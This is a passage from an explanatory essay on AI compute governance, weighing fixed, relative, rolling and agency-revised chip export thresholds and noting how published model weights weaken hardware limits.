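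Publishing a model's weights can turn the first danger into the others. Epoch AI finds that in early 2026, the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A limit on training hardware may delay a dangerous model or reduce the number of companies that can make one. Once the developer publishes the weights, the limit no longer affects who can use the model, though running the largest models still takes a lot of memory.

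### Should thresholds stay fixed or move?

A fixed chip threshold is easy for companies to plan around, leaves less room for lobbying, and seems to suit a danger that depends on an absolute level of ability. But the threshold covers more of the products on sale as chips improve, while better algorithms let developers do more with the chips still below it. To keep a particular ability out of reach, officials would have to lower the threshold over time, which would affect more and more harmless products.

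A government that mainly wants to stay ahead of a rival could instead tie the threshold to the best chip available. The limit of 4,800 TPP that BIS set in 2022 was about 30 percent of the H100's TPP. If BIS had fixed the limit at 30 percent of the TPP of Nvidia's best chip, the limit would now be about 60,000 TPP, assuming that Nvidia's claimed speed for Rubin counts only dense operations. Nvidia could then sell the B300 freely in China. The relative gap between the best American and exportable chips would have stayed the same, but Chinese developers would have chips more than three times as powerful as the H100, which BIS set out to deny them in 2022.

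The House Select Committee on China proposed a different index in August 2025, in a letter that Adamson and colleagues cite. Its "rolling" threshold would rise with the quality of the chips China can make itself. The argument is that the United States gains little by refusing to sell what a buyer can get at home. However, officials would need to know what Chinese factories can produce in quantity. Adamson and colleagues found five estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, and the highest was more than three times the lowest.

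The third option is to let an agency revise the threshold whenever the evidence changes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that an expert panel meet regularly and that regulators have the power to act fast on its advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that training thresholds may need very frequent updates because algorithms improve quickly. An agency can respond to changes that no formula would cover, such as the arrival of reasoning models. But it can be slow, as BIS was with the A800, or set the limit to suit products already on sale, which GAO complained had happened with the supercomputer controls.

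*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about whether governments should use thresholds on computing power at all, and suggests combining such thresholds with capability test results. The California report and *Beyond Training* both describe a training threshold as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Governments can't rely on capability tests alone, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

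A filter of this kind works less well for chip exports. After a large training run, officials can leave the model alone if it proves harmless, or demand safeguards before its release if it is dangerous. But BIS has to decide about a chip before the buyer has trained anything on it, and it can't easily get the chip back. Decisions about rented chips are easier to revise, since a data centre can cut off a customer.
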